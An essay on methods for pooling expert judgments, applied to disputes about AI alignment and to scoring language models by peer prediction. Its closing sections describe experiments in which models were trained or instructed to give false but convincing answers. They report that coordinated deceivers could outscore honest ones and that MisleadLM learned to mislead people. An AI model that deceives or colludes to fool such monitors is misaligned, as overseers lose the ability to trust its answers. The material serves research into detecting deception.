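1. Yes voters give the other camp a 58 percent chance of voting yes, and no voters give it 26 percent. Only one starting figure fits both, which is that a camp had a 38 percent chance of voting yes before anyone saw any evidence.
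2. Yes voters give yes a 63 percent chance and no voters give it 10 percent. Weighting these by 38 and 62 percent gives the prior, 30 percent.
3. In odds, the yes camp's belief is 12 to 7, the no camp's is 3 to 28, and the prior is 3 to 7. Multiplying the two camps' odds and dividing by the prior odds, so that the prior counts only once, gives 3 to 7.
4. Yes therefore has a 30 percent chance, and he picks no.

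This achieves the best possible accuracy of 86.4 percent. It also distinguishes the two situations, which votes and predictions alone could not do. In the second situation, yes voters would report 86 percent and no voters 28 percent, so the same steps would give 71 percent.

The calculation works only if the camps have independent evidence, start from the same prior and are equally likely to go wrong. It also gives a camp a reason to pose as several. If the no voters presented themselves as two camps, the organiser would count their evidence twice and put yes at 10 percent instead of 30. He would need a way to identify camps without relying on what people said about themselves. Many experts belong partly to several groups, and some may not realise how much of their evidence came from the same few sources as their colleagues'.

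### Finding the camps in the answers

When people have answered many similar questions, the organiser can look for groups in their answers. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to set payments. It builds on an earlier impossibility result for cases where people interpret what they see in different ways and the organiser doesn't know how. If he collects only their answers, no payment rule can give all of them a strict reason to be honest on a single question. Answers to many questions let him learn how people differ.

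In one example, students grade one another's essays. Some grade accurately, some give only A or E, and some give good essays bad grades and bad essays good ones. The method clusters students who grade alike, then applies correlated agreement to each pair of clusters, so an extreme grader's A can earn a reward when paired with an accurate grader's B.

Clustering greatly reduces the amount of data needed. With 100 students there are 4,950 pairs to learn about, but with five clusters there are only 15, counting each cluster paired with itself. But people within a cluster are not identical, so some of them still have a reason to lie. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this incentive from eight existing datasets of online workers' judgments, on tasks such as identifying birds and rating search results. With about one cluster for every seven workers, an average worker could gain less than 20 percent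 of her expected payment by lying.

This result is encouraging for crowdsourcing, but none of the workers in these datasets were paid this way. The researchers also used the correct answers to work out how each worker behaved, and did not measure the further error from learning how the clusters relate.

Clustering by itself does nothing about shared mistakes, because a mistake shared by a whole camp predicts its members' answers very well. If the organiser has many questions like the one in the 60–40 example and pays for agreement minus chance agreement, two members of the same camp always agree and earn 0.47 on average, while two members of different camps agree 68 percent of the time and earn 0.15. If one camp ignored its evidence and adopted an arbitrary shared answer to each question, saying yes as often as before, its members would still earn an average of 0.47 when paired with one another.

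The organiser could fix this by comparing people only with members of other camps. Experts would then earn nothing for repeating a house view unrelated to the truth. But honest experts would earn 0.15 points instead of 0.47, so the organiser would have to pay about three times as much per point to reward the same effort. A specialist whose evidence only her own camp can understand would also have nobody to confirm it.

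### Correcting for shared information

Other researchers try to remove the effect of shared information from the combined estimate. Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask each person for her own estimate and for the average she expects from everyone else. Their simplest correction, called the minimal pivot, is

2 × (average estimate) − (average prediction of others' estimates).

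Suppose a published figure leads everyone to estimate a quantity at 40. Half the panel also have private evidence, which varies from person to person but averages 60, and they give it the same weight as the published figure. They estimate 50 on average and the rest say 40, so the panel's average is 45. The people with no private evidence expect everyone to say 40. The informed half know that others have private evidence too, but can only guess at it from their own, so they predict an average of 42.5. The average prediction across the panel is 41.25. The pivot moves the estimate from 45 to 48.75, which is in the right direction but well short of 60.

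Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, doubles the correction, which would give 52.5. He proves that this is the largest correction of its kind that never does worse on average than the simple mean in a large crowd, regardless of what share of people have private evidence or how strong it is. To reach 60, the organiser would have to multiply the gap of 3.75 by four, but could only work out that multiplier by knowing how many people were informed and how much weight they gave to what they knew.

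The proof assumes that each informed person has different private evidence, so that their errors cancel out. In a camp, they all have the same evidence. Rilling compares the methods on coin-flipping experiments in which Palley and Soll tested both cases. People saw some flips of a biased coin and estimated its chance of landing heads. When everyone had private flips, the minimal pivot reduced the typical error from 7.5 to 5.3 percentage points. When all the informed people saw the same extra flips, the error fell only from 9.3 to 8.5, which was not statistically significant, and the larger correction did no better. There were 24 trials with shared flips and 72 with private flips, so an improvement was also harder to detect in the shared case.

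The 60–40 example shows where the correction goes wrong. The table gives the panel's probability for yes under each method.

| Larger camp | Smaller camp | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63% | 74% | 87% |
| Yes | No | 42% | 44% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 31% | 33% | 30% |
| No | No | 10% | 3% | 3% |

When the camps agree, the pivot treats their combined evidence as stronger than either camp's alone and moves the estimate closer to the truth. When they disagree, it moves the estimate slightly further away. The pivot is still better than the simple average for an organiser who wants a good average record over many questions, but it doesn't help one who convened a panel because the experts are divided.

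A different correction might suit a particular pattern of shared evidence, but *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) points out that no single method is best for every pattern. Learning the pattern from past cases is rarely practical. According to *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022), the number of past cases the organiser needs grows exponentially with the number of experts if there is no limit on how their evidence may be correlated. Twenty experts can answer a yes-or-no question in more than a million combinations, and the organiser would have to learn how likely each one is when the answer is yes and when it is no. The number of cases needed does not depend on the number of experts if their evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, but the correction is needed because the experts are correlated.

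### Requiring support from every camp

A cautious organiser could accept an answer only if every camp supports it, and otherwise report that the panel is divided. In the 60–40 example, the camps agree 68 percent of the time, and when they do, they are right 94 percent of the time. The rule doesn't use camp sizes or predictions, so neither camp can win by misreporting them. If members of the same camp have independent evidence, the organiser could apply the surprisingly popular rule within each camp, asking members to predict only their own camp's vote, and then check whether the results match.

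This gives him no answer in the other 32 percent of cases, where he most needs help. It also gives every camp a veto, so a small group could block an answer indefinitely for bad reasons or to protect its members' funding. The organiser would again have to decide which groups to count, and if he counted a few determined dissenters as a camp, they could block every answer.

Agreement between camps is also weaker evidence if the camps rely on the same information. Suppose that on half of all questions, both camps in the example unknowingly use the same evidence, perhaps because their different sources trace back to one experiment. Each camp is still right 80 percent of the time. They now agree on 84 percent of questions instead of 68 percent, but when they agree, they are right only 86 percent of the time instead of 94 percent. An organiser who judged the panel by how often its camps agreed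 would wrongly think it had improved.

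## Applying the methods to disputes about AI alignment

Whether these methods could help an alignment panel depends largely on the question. Recent surveys of people who work on AI contain many disputed propositions, and some suit the methods much better than others.

### Three disputed propositions

In the first dispute, which may eventually be settled, researchers disagree about whether a deceptive AI could hide unwanted behaviour from the tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, put the question to a vote in 2026. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84 percent of voters on a public forum thought deceptive AIs could do this. A panel of 14 invited researchers was much less sure, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to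 +5.

A laboratory could train a model to misbehave and conceal it, then check whether the tools detect it. The test would have to be staged, because nobody would notice a deployed AI that hid its behaviour successfully. One panelist thought that deception would work only if developers put strong training pressure on the model or gave it great influence over training. The question therefore has a fixed answer only once the organiser specifies the tool, the model and the training. The organiser can then promise to run the test and pay for accuracy.

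The second proposition is counterfactual. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies* asked whether "robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining", the first stage of training, when a language model learns from a huge amount of text. If every developer intervenes then and the models turn out well, nobody will learn whether they would have turned out well anyway. A developer could refute the claim by building a robustly aligned model without intervening during pretraining, but failing to build one would not prove the claim, because a better method applied later in training might have worked.

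The third is conceptual. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives". About 37 percent agreed, and the average answer was almost exactly neutral. Two experts could expect the same behaviour from a system and still disagree about whether its goals were its own. The organiser could borrow a definition from CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which contrasts role-playing with goals that persist across contexts, and ask whether a system's goals persist. Some experts would object that this is a different question.

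| | Hiding from interpretability tools | Need to intervene in pretraining | Tools without their own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fixed answer? | Yes, for a named tool and model | Yes, if "robust" is defined, but it may never be observable | Not until the experts agree what "own goals" means |
| Do experts have private evidence? | Probably, from unpublished tests | Yes, mainly at companies that train large models | Little |
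| Do they share a prior? | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| Can they predict colleagues' votes? | Unknown | Insiders perhaps better than outsiders | Perhaps, if they know the two sides |

The pretraining question comes closest to meeting the conditions for the surprisingly popular rule. Few people have pretrained a large model, and those who have done so probably know which of their results outsiders haven't seen. They may also have a commercial interest in the answer, and the rule gives them no incentive to be candid. For the question about tools, a truth-serum survey could at least encourage experts to answer honestly, but the surprisingly popular rule is useful only if the question has a correct answer.

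Vague wording alone can also make an answer surprisingly popular. One commenter told CaML that he did not know how to answer the questions because, depending on the definitions, he could strongly agree or strongly disagree. He could say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, already existed or never would. If half a panel reads a question one way and expects everyone else to do the same, an answer can get more votes than predicted even if no one has special knowledge.

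CaML did not report any vote predictions. It ran the polls partly because people it had spoken to had "wildly different perceptions of the balance of opinions", so any predictions might have been inaccurate.

### What alignment researchers expect of one another

AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, ran the survey that comes closest to collecting vote predictions in this field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes how about 125 alignment researchers rated their agreement with a series of statements, and then rated how far they thought the alignment community as a whole believed each one.

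| Statement | Researchers' own views | What they expected of the community |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive within five years | Most did not expect it | Would generally expect it |
| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive | Generally disagreed | Would generally agree |
| Alignment should be more multidisciplinary | More than 55% agreed | Would be lukewarm |

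The researchers were much better at predicting which kinds of research their colleagues found promising. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, they were also more optimistic than they had expected about making significant progress on alignment before AGI.

The 2024 survey does not establish that the surprisingly popular answer was that AGI was more than five years away, because the researchers predicted the community's overall opinion, not the share of people who held it. Suppose 60 percent of a community agrees with a statement and everyone knows this. They could all strongly agree that the community as a whole believes it, and would then appear to have overestimated its support. AE Studio suggests that a future survey could ask people to predict the full distribution of answers, which would solve this problem.

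The sample is another difficulty, because AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through posts on online forums but asked them about the whole community. Respondents may have judged the community correctly and been wrong only about the people who replied.

Even with proper vote predictions, the result on AGI might only reflect whose views get the most attention. In written comments, some respondents described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. If those leaders expected AGI soon, other researchers would have overestimated how common that view was, and the opposite view would have been surprisingly popular whether or not it was right.

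### What philosophers expect of one another

Philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries, and surveys have recorded both their answers and their predictions of how their colleagues would answer. For *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments to answer 30 questions, and 931 did. In a second survey, the metasurvey, 216 people from the same target group predicted what percentage would give each answer. These data avoid both problems with the AE Studio data.

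Here are the results for three questions. The percentages leave out people who did not choose one of the two sides.

| Question | Majority answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes (moral realism) | 53% | 67% | Yes |
| Is the mind wholly physical? | Yes (physicalism) | 72% | 68% | No |
| Does knowledge come from experience or from reason? | Experience (empiricism) | 67% | 56% | Reason (rationalism) |

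The surprisingly popular answer matches the majority's on 14 of the 21 questions with two possible answers and differs on six. The remaining question is a tie. On four of the six, the actual and predicted shares differ by about a percentage point or less, which could easily be chance.

That leaves physicalism and empiricism. The rule is poorly suited to the empiricism question because 37 percent of philosophers chose neither side, a larger group than either the empiricists or the rationalists. Some took an intermediate view, and about 10 percent said the question was too unclear to answer.

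The physicalism result is harder to dismiss. About 32 percent of those who took a side rejected physicalism, compared with a prediction of 28 percent. This would count in favour of the minority if philosophers had independent private evidence about the mind, but most of their evidence consists of published arguments. A simpler explanation for the gap is that philosophers who often hear colleagues take physicalism for granted overestimate its support. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that a view becomes received wisdom because most people believe that most people hold it.

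Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophical views tend to come in packages, and that people who reject physicalism are also more likely to believe in God. If philosophers had simply underestimated the size of that camp, theism should also have got more support than predicted. It got less (17 percent, against a predicted 24), so that mistake alone can't explain both results.

The data offer some support for the theory behind the rule. People who predicted the results accurately tended to hold the views whose support the group underestimated most, as one would expect if people treat their own opinions as evidence about their colleagues. On average, though, respondents underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4 points. These findings are compatible because most people hold majority views, and the group underestimated support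 for most of those.

Bourget and Chalmers also did not pay for accurate predictions. They explain in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that they considered a prize but did not want to encourage people to guess when they had no idea. The average individual prediction was off by about 15 points.

So the metasurvey shows philosophers that their colleagues agree on many questions more than they thought, but it gives them little reason to abandon physicalism. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers tracked how views had changed since 2009. An organiser could use such data to test whether surprisingly popular views gain support over time, although a view can gain support without being true.

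### Two sides that did not converge

Experts who disagree about AI risk seem to differ too much in their starting assumptions to share a common prior. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The estimates range from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky). People who shared a prior could disagree this much only if they had seen very different evidence, and much of the evidence is public.

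Field found that experts' opinions formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. On a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 1.3 for the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while academics averaged 2.9. Of the people who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15 percent agreed with the statement, compared with 41 percent of the others.

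Field thinks that some scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. If so, the worried experts might be the informed minority that the surprisingly popular rule is meant to find. But people may also read that literature because they are already worried. Familiarity with one central concept, instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different aims would all seek things like self-preservation), also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their opinions. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted responded, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

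The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to change their minds. Its 2022 tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, had revealed large disagreements about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, the institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work out why. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The forecasts in the table are medians.

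| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

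The two sides barely converged. The concerned group's odds of a catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the gap. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Two people who share a prior and trust each other's reasoning should arrive at the same probability after pooling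 their evidence, but these groups still gave different probabilities after eight weeks of discussion.

The surprisingly popular rule would not have helped either. By the end, everyone knew roughly what everyone else thought. If the institute had asked them to vote on whether the risk was above 5 percent, they could have predicted the nearly even split, and neither answer would have been more popular than expected.

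The institute also found that both groups considered their peers' future opinions highly informative. Many participants would change their estimates if people whose judgment they trusted changed theirs. That may be sensible, but a later vote by the same people would then contain even less independent evidence.

### Paying forecasters to predict forecasters

Two other methods were designed for questions like these. One is reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's median. To explain why this might lead people to work carefully, Karger and colleagues use the example of three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. It would be an equilibrium for all three to say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling.

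If one of them, Anna, always does the work and the others know it, they can win only by doing the work too. This holds only if they believe that everyone who does the work will reach the same answer. That is a reasonable assumption for many questions, but the participants in the AI collaboration worked for weeks and still ended with estimates of 0.12 percent and 20 percent.

Suppose an organiser used reciprocal scoring with these 22 people. If he put the sceptics in one group and the concerned participants in the other, each group would earn the most by giving the other's answer. If he mixed them, each group's target would depend on the other's makeup. In a group of 11 who reported their own views, the median would probably belong to a sceptic if there were six sceptics and to a concerned participant if there were five, so replacing one person could change the answer a great deal.

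Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using such scores for other judgments too, including which forecasting questions are most informative and which policies would reduce risk most. This might be a better use of the method, since people who disagree about the size of a risk could still agree on how to study it. But the AI collaboration gives only limited support for this, because the concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AIs harmfully seeking power.

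The other method is the self-resolving prediction market, which Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The organiser pays the last few traders a flat fee and scores the others against the final forecast. If the final forecast is q, a trader who forecast p receives

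q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with the final forecast in place of the truth. The last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts, so hers should be the best informed. With a common prior and honest traders, each trader should expect the final forecast to equal her own on average, because if she expected it to be higher, she would already have raised hers. If her report had no effect on later traders, she would therefore get the highest expected score by reporting honestly.

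But her report does affect them. In the panel with two coins, one lands heads 85 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. Suppose the traders forecast whether the first coin is in use. A trader who tosses heads thinks this is 65 percent likely. If only one trader follows her, she expects to score −0.65 by being honest and −0.58 by pretending she tossed tails, because her lie makes the final forecast easier to predict. If two traders follow, honesty is very slightly better. If many follow, their tosses reveal the coin whatever she says, and lying lowers her expected score to −1.09. Enough new information must therefore arrive after each trader who is scored.

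Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when traders share a common prior. Without one, a trader no longer expects the final forecast to match her own. Suppose a concerned expert believes that the risk is 20 percent and thinks the last trader is equally likely to say 20 percent or 0.12 percent. She expects a final forecast of about 10 percent on average, so her most profitable report is 10 percent. She is guessing what someone else will say, as the entrants do in Keynes's newspaper competition.

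### Disputes that events can settle

An organiser could try these methods on disputes about AI that events have since settled, such as the questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by 2025. But panel members may already know those answers, so the organiser needs questions whose answers they don't yet know.

AE Studio's question about AGI comes close, provided that people can agree on what counts as AGI, and its five years will be up in 2029. The questions from the AI collaboration are more precise. One of the best is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find by 2030 that an AI can do things such as replicate itself and avoid being shut down. An organiser could collect votes and predictions today on any of these questions that are still open.

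Experiments that laboratories have finished but not published would be a faster source of answers. Because the results already exist, the organiser can pay participants for accuracy within weeks. The organiser would have to exclude anyone who had seen the results, or at least record who had.

The easiest questions to settle may have little to do with the main dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, both popular subjects for forecasts, did little to explain why its participants disagreed. It is also unclear how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100.

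### A panel on one alignment method

If the organiser still wants to know whether a particular alignment method would work on AI systems far more capable than people, he could run the panel as follows.

1. **Settle the wording.** He asks whether current evidence favours the view that the method would work, and defines "work". He then gives people from both sides a dozen invented test results to sort into successes and failures. If the two sides sort them differently, he rewrites the question.
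2. **Recruit from both sides.** He finds 60 people who lean toward the "tool" view and 60 who lean toward the "agent" view, using their answers to statements like Field's. He also asks which papers and colleagues influenced them most, to see how much evidence they share. Supporters and critics of the method each nominate half of the candidates.
3. **Ask test questions.** Everyone answers about 70 questions on unpublished experiments, including tests of the method on weaker systems. Each person votes, predicts the votes on her own side and gives a probability, which the organiser scores against the result.
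4. **Ask the main question privately.** Everyone votes and predicts her own side's vote before any discussion. The organiser asks for each person's own reading of the evidence, as the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) did when asking people not to defer to others.
5. **Keep the payments simple.** He pays a flat fee for the vote on the main question and a small bonus for accurate vote predictions, which he can check. Nobody earns more because her answer is surprisingly popular.
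6. **Compare the two sides.** He applies the surprisingly popular rule to each side separately. He announces an answer only if the two results match and the rule did better than a majority vote on the test questions. Otherwise he reports that the panel is divided.

Letting both sides nominate candidates is meant to prevent the kind of complaint one commenter made about *Survey of AI safety*, a poll of people invited to a gathering on AI risk. The commenter said the organisers had chosen people partly for their shared outlook, given them memos promoting it, and then presented their agreement as the opinion of the field's leaders.

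With 60 people on each side, the organiser should ignore small gaps between a side's actual vote and the vote its members predicted. If opinion is evenly divided, chance will often move a side's vote by 6 or 7 percentage points, so he might require a gap of at least 13. Only eight of the 21 two-answer questions in the philosophy survey had a gap that large. The panel may well end without an answer, particularly if members of each side know their colleagues' opinions and predict the vote accurately.

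The third step is the weakest. If the rule does badly on the test questions, the organiser has good reason not to use it. But if it does well, that may be because some members know how laboratory experiments tend to turn out and realise that others do not. Nobody has worked with a system far more capable than people, so on the main question there may be no such group.

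## Language models as the respondents

People who supervise language models face a problem like the alignment panel's. If a model knows more than they do, they can't reliably mark its answers. Developers often have a second language model judge the answers, but a weak judge may be easy to fool. Qiu and colleagues instead use peer prediction, scoring an answer by how much it helps a small, weak model predict another model's answer.

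### Source, target and expert

The source is the model whose answer the organiser is scoring. The target is another model that has answered the same question. The expert, despite its name, can be much weaker than both. It estimates how likely the target's answer was, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. For source s, target t and expert j, the score is

log Prⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Prⱼ(Aₜ),

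where Aₛ and Aₜ are the two answers. Each participant takes turns as source and target, and its total is the sum over all targets and experts.

In the earlier product example, an expert that knew the prior would give a "high" report from the target a probability of 0.55 before seeing the source's report, and 0.664 after seeing that the source had said "high". If the target also said "high", the source would score log(0.664/0.55), or 0.19. If the target said "low", the source would score -0.29. For honest reviewers the average score is 0.032, the mutual information calculated earlier.

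The method can also score the expert's forecasts with the logarithmic rule. Qiu and colleagues left this score out of their experiments because small models worked well as experts and seem less likely to deceive.

### Reviews and other free text

Most earlier payment rules need a short list of possible answers, because the organiser has to count how often each pair of answers occurs. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so it can compare answers that are paragraphs long. In 2024, Lu and colleagues used language models for peer prediction in peer review, and Qiu and colleagues build on that work.

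Suppose two referees review a paper, and an expert forecasts the second review before and after reading the first. If the first referee writes that a lemma fails for even numbers, a careful second referee is more likely to mention the same gap, so the first earns a high score. If the first writes only that the paper is clear and interesting, the expert learns almost nothing about the second review. The organiser can show the expert the paper's abstract before both forecasts, so that referees earn nothing for repeating it. But two referees who skim the paper and complain about the small type in its figures will also help the expert predict each other's reviews. Free text contains many more of these low-effort signals than a star rating does, and the organiser can't list them all.

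The length of the target's answer also affects the score. Suppose a target writes 400 words of reasoning and then a one-letter answer. If the source's text raises the average probability of each word from 30 to 33 percent, the reasoning adds 38 points to the source's score. Raising the probability of the correct letter from 25 to 90 percent adds only 1.3 points. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning dominates their scores, since typical answers were 300 to 1,000 words long. Before each forecast, they show the expert the target's answers to three other questions, so that the source gets less credit for text the expert could predict from the target's usual style.

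### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy afterwards.

1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate.
2. To produce material for retraining, they had four copies of Llama answer each question. They instructed one of the four to give false but convincing answers.
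3. An expert with only 135 million parameters scored the answers.
4. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, which gave 120,000 pairs, and trained the deceptive model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining on the verdicts of a model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

The result is encouraging, but the training repaired a fault that the researchers had introduced themselves. Three of the four copies that produced the training answers were honest, so an answer that resembled the others was usually honest. The same training made little difference to the accuracy of an ordinary Llama.

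### Small experts and large deceivers

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Model judges did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to work better as the size gap grew.

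They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone and learns little from the informant. A weak juror depends on the informant, so a false report harms the forecast much more and lowers the informant's score more.

The same paper also reports how strongly the scores correlated with the correctness of answers, as distinct from their honesty. The table gives these correlations for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

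| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the results by domain, the correlation rose to 0.50. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The conceptual part of the alignment dispute is probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

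They recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but the organiser needs an answer key for those questions and has to assume that an expert that does well on them will also do well on the rest.

The theory does not fully explain why the method works. Qiu and colleagues reason that a well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, but not the other way round. But if the expert's probabilities are consistent, Bayes' rule implies that each answer changes the other's probability by the same factor. For example, if Alice's answer doubles the probability of Bob's, then Bob's doubles the probability of Alice's. Two participants would therefore always tie if neither can serve as its own target, as the proofs require.

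In practice they did not tie. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest answer scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the models used. The differences presumably come from inconsistencies in the experts' probabilities, and they don't follow a simple pattern. The best result came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and participants with 1.5 billion, and the worst from an expert with 3 billion and participants with 7 billion.

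### When most of the participants deceive

If the score depends on how well answers predict one another, deceivers might do well once there are enough of them. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and an expert of similar size. A single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them.

A smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, did better. It still favoured honest answers when two of the four participants were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were. In general, a participant would also have raised its own score by switching to honest answers, whatever the others did.

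These models did not coordinate, however; each deceiver was only instructed to be convincing and wrong. Models that did coordinate could agree on a false answer to each question and so predict one another very well. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a single deceptive participant, and they leave collusion as an open problem.

Most of the experiments also used artificial deception, which came from instructions or from training on false answers. The exception is a test with MisleadLM, which other researchers had trained on human feedback in the usual way and which had learned to mislead people as a result. Peer prediction showed a similar pattern there, again doing well with weak experts. But MisleadLM is a version of Llama 2, and most of the other models date from 2024. Far more capable models have appeared since, and one might learn to exploit the expert's weaknesses in ways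 that these could not.

### Two theorems about honest models

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, which here means they agree on how likely every combination of honest answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The proof uses the data processing inequality, as does the proof for mutual-information payments.

The theorem assumes that a model's only private information is its own answer, right or wrong. Suppose a question has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and the expert expects 60 percent of models to give the wrong one. The expert raises this estimate to 70 percent after seeing a source give the wrong answer, and lowers it to 45 percent after seeing a source give the correct one. A source that knows the correct answer, and also knows that 90 percent of the other models will give the wrong one, can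 expect to score −0.23 for answering correctly and +0.11 for answering wrongly. This source is in the same position as the economist who can guess how the computer scientists on her panel will rate a proposal.

The second theorem drops the shared prior. Each participant and expert may have a different prior, as long as all of these are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

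(16B/ε) × log(B/ε + |A|/δ).

B combines limits on how strongly one answer can predict another and on how far the priors can differ. ε is the average gain from lying that the organiser will tolerate, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Qiu and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question with four options, where nobody gives any option less than a 1 percent chance. B could then be as high as about 9. If the organiser tolerates a gain of 0.1 points and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts. Even if B were 1, it would require 720 of each. The training experiment had four participants and one expert. The theorem gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one, so a smaller group may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

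The independence assumption may be harder to meet than the required number of respondents. Developers train their models on much of the same text and build some models from others, so an organiser who recruited 7,500 models would have far fewer than 7,500 independent draws.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Several recent studies have found that language models tend to be wrong together, which makes a large group of them less able to correct one another than if their errors were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on public benchmarks and finds substantial agreement between pairs of models even on questions both got wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of such questions. More accurate models also had more closely related errors, so the problem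 may not go away as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which model is correct when most are wrong.

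Forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, it cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the earlier formula for correlated experts, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3. Three human forecasters would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

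When language models share errors, the scores still reward them for answering honestly, as they would any group of respondents with shared errors. But training the models on those scores would reinforce the errors. If all the models make the same mistake, the organiser has no group without it to compare them with.

The same difficulty applies to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the Bayesian truth serum score as a training reward to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. The paper models the respondents' signals as independent draws from an unknown distribution of answers. If that distribution favours a wrong answer, honest respondents will mostly report it.

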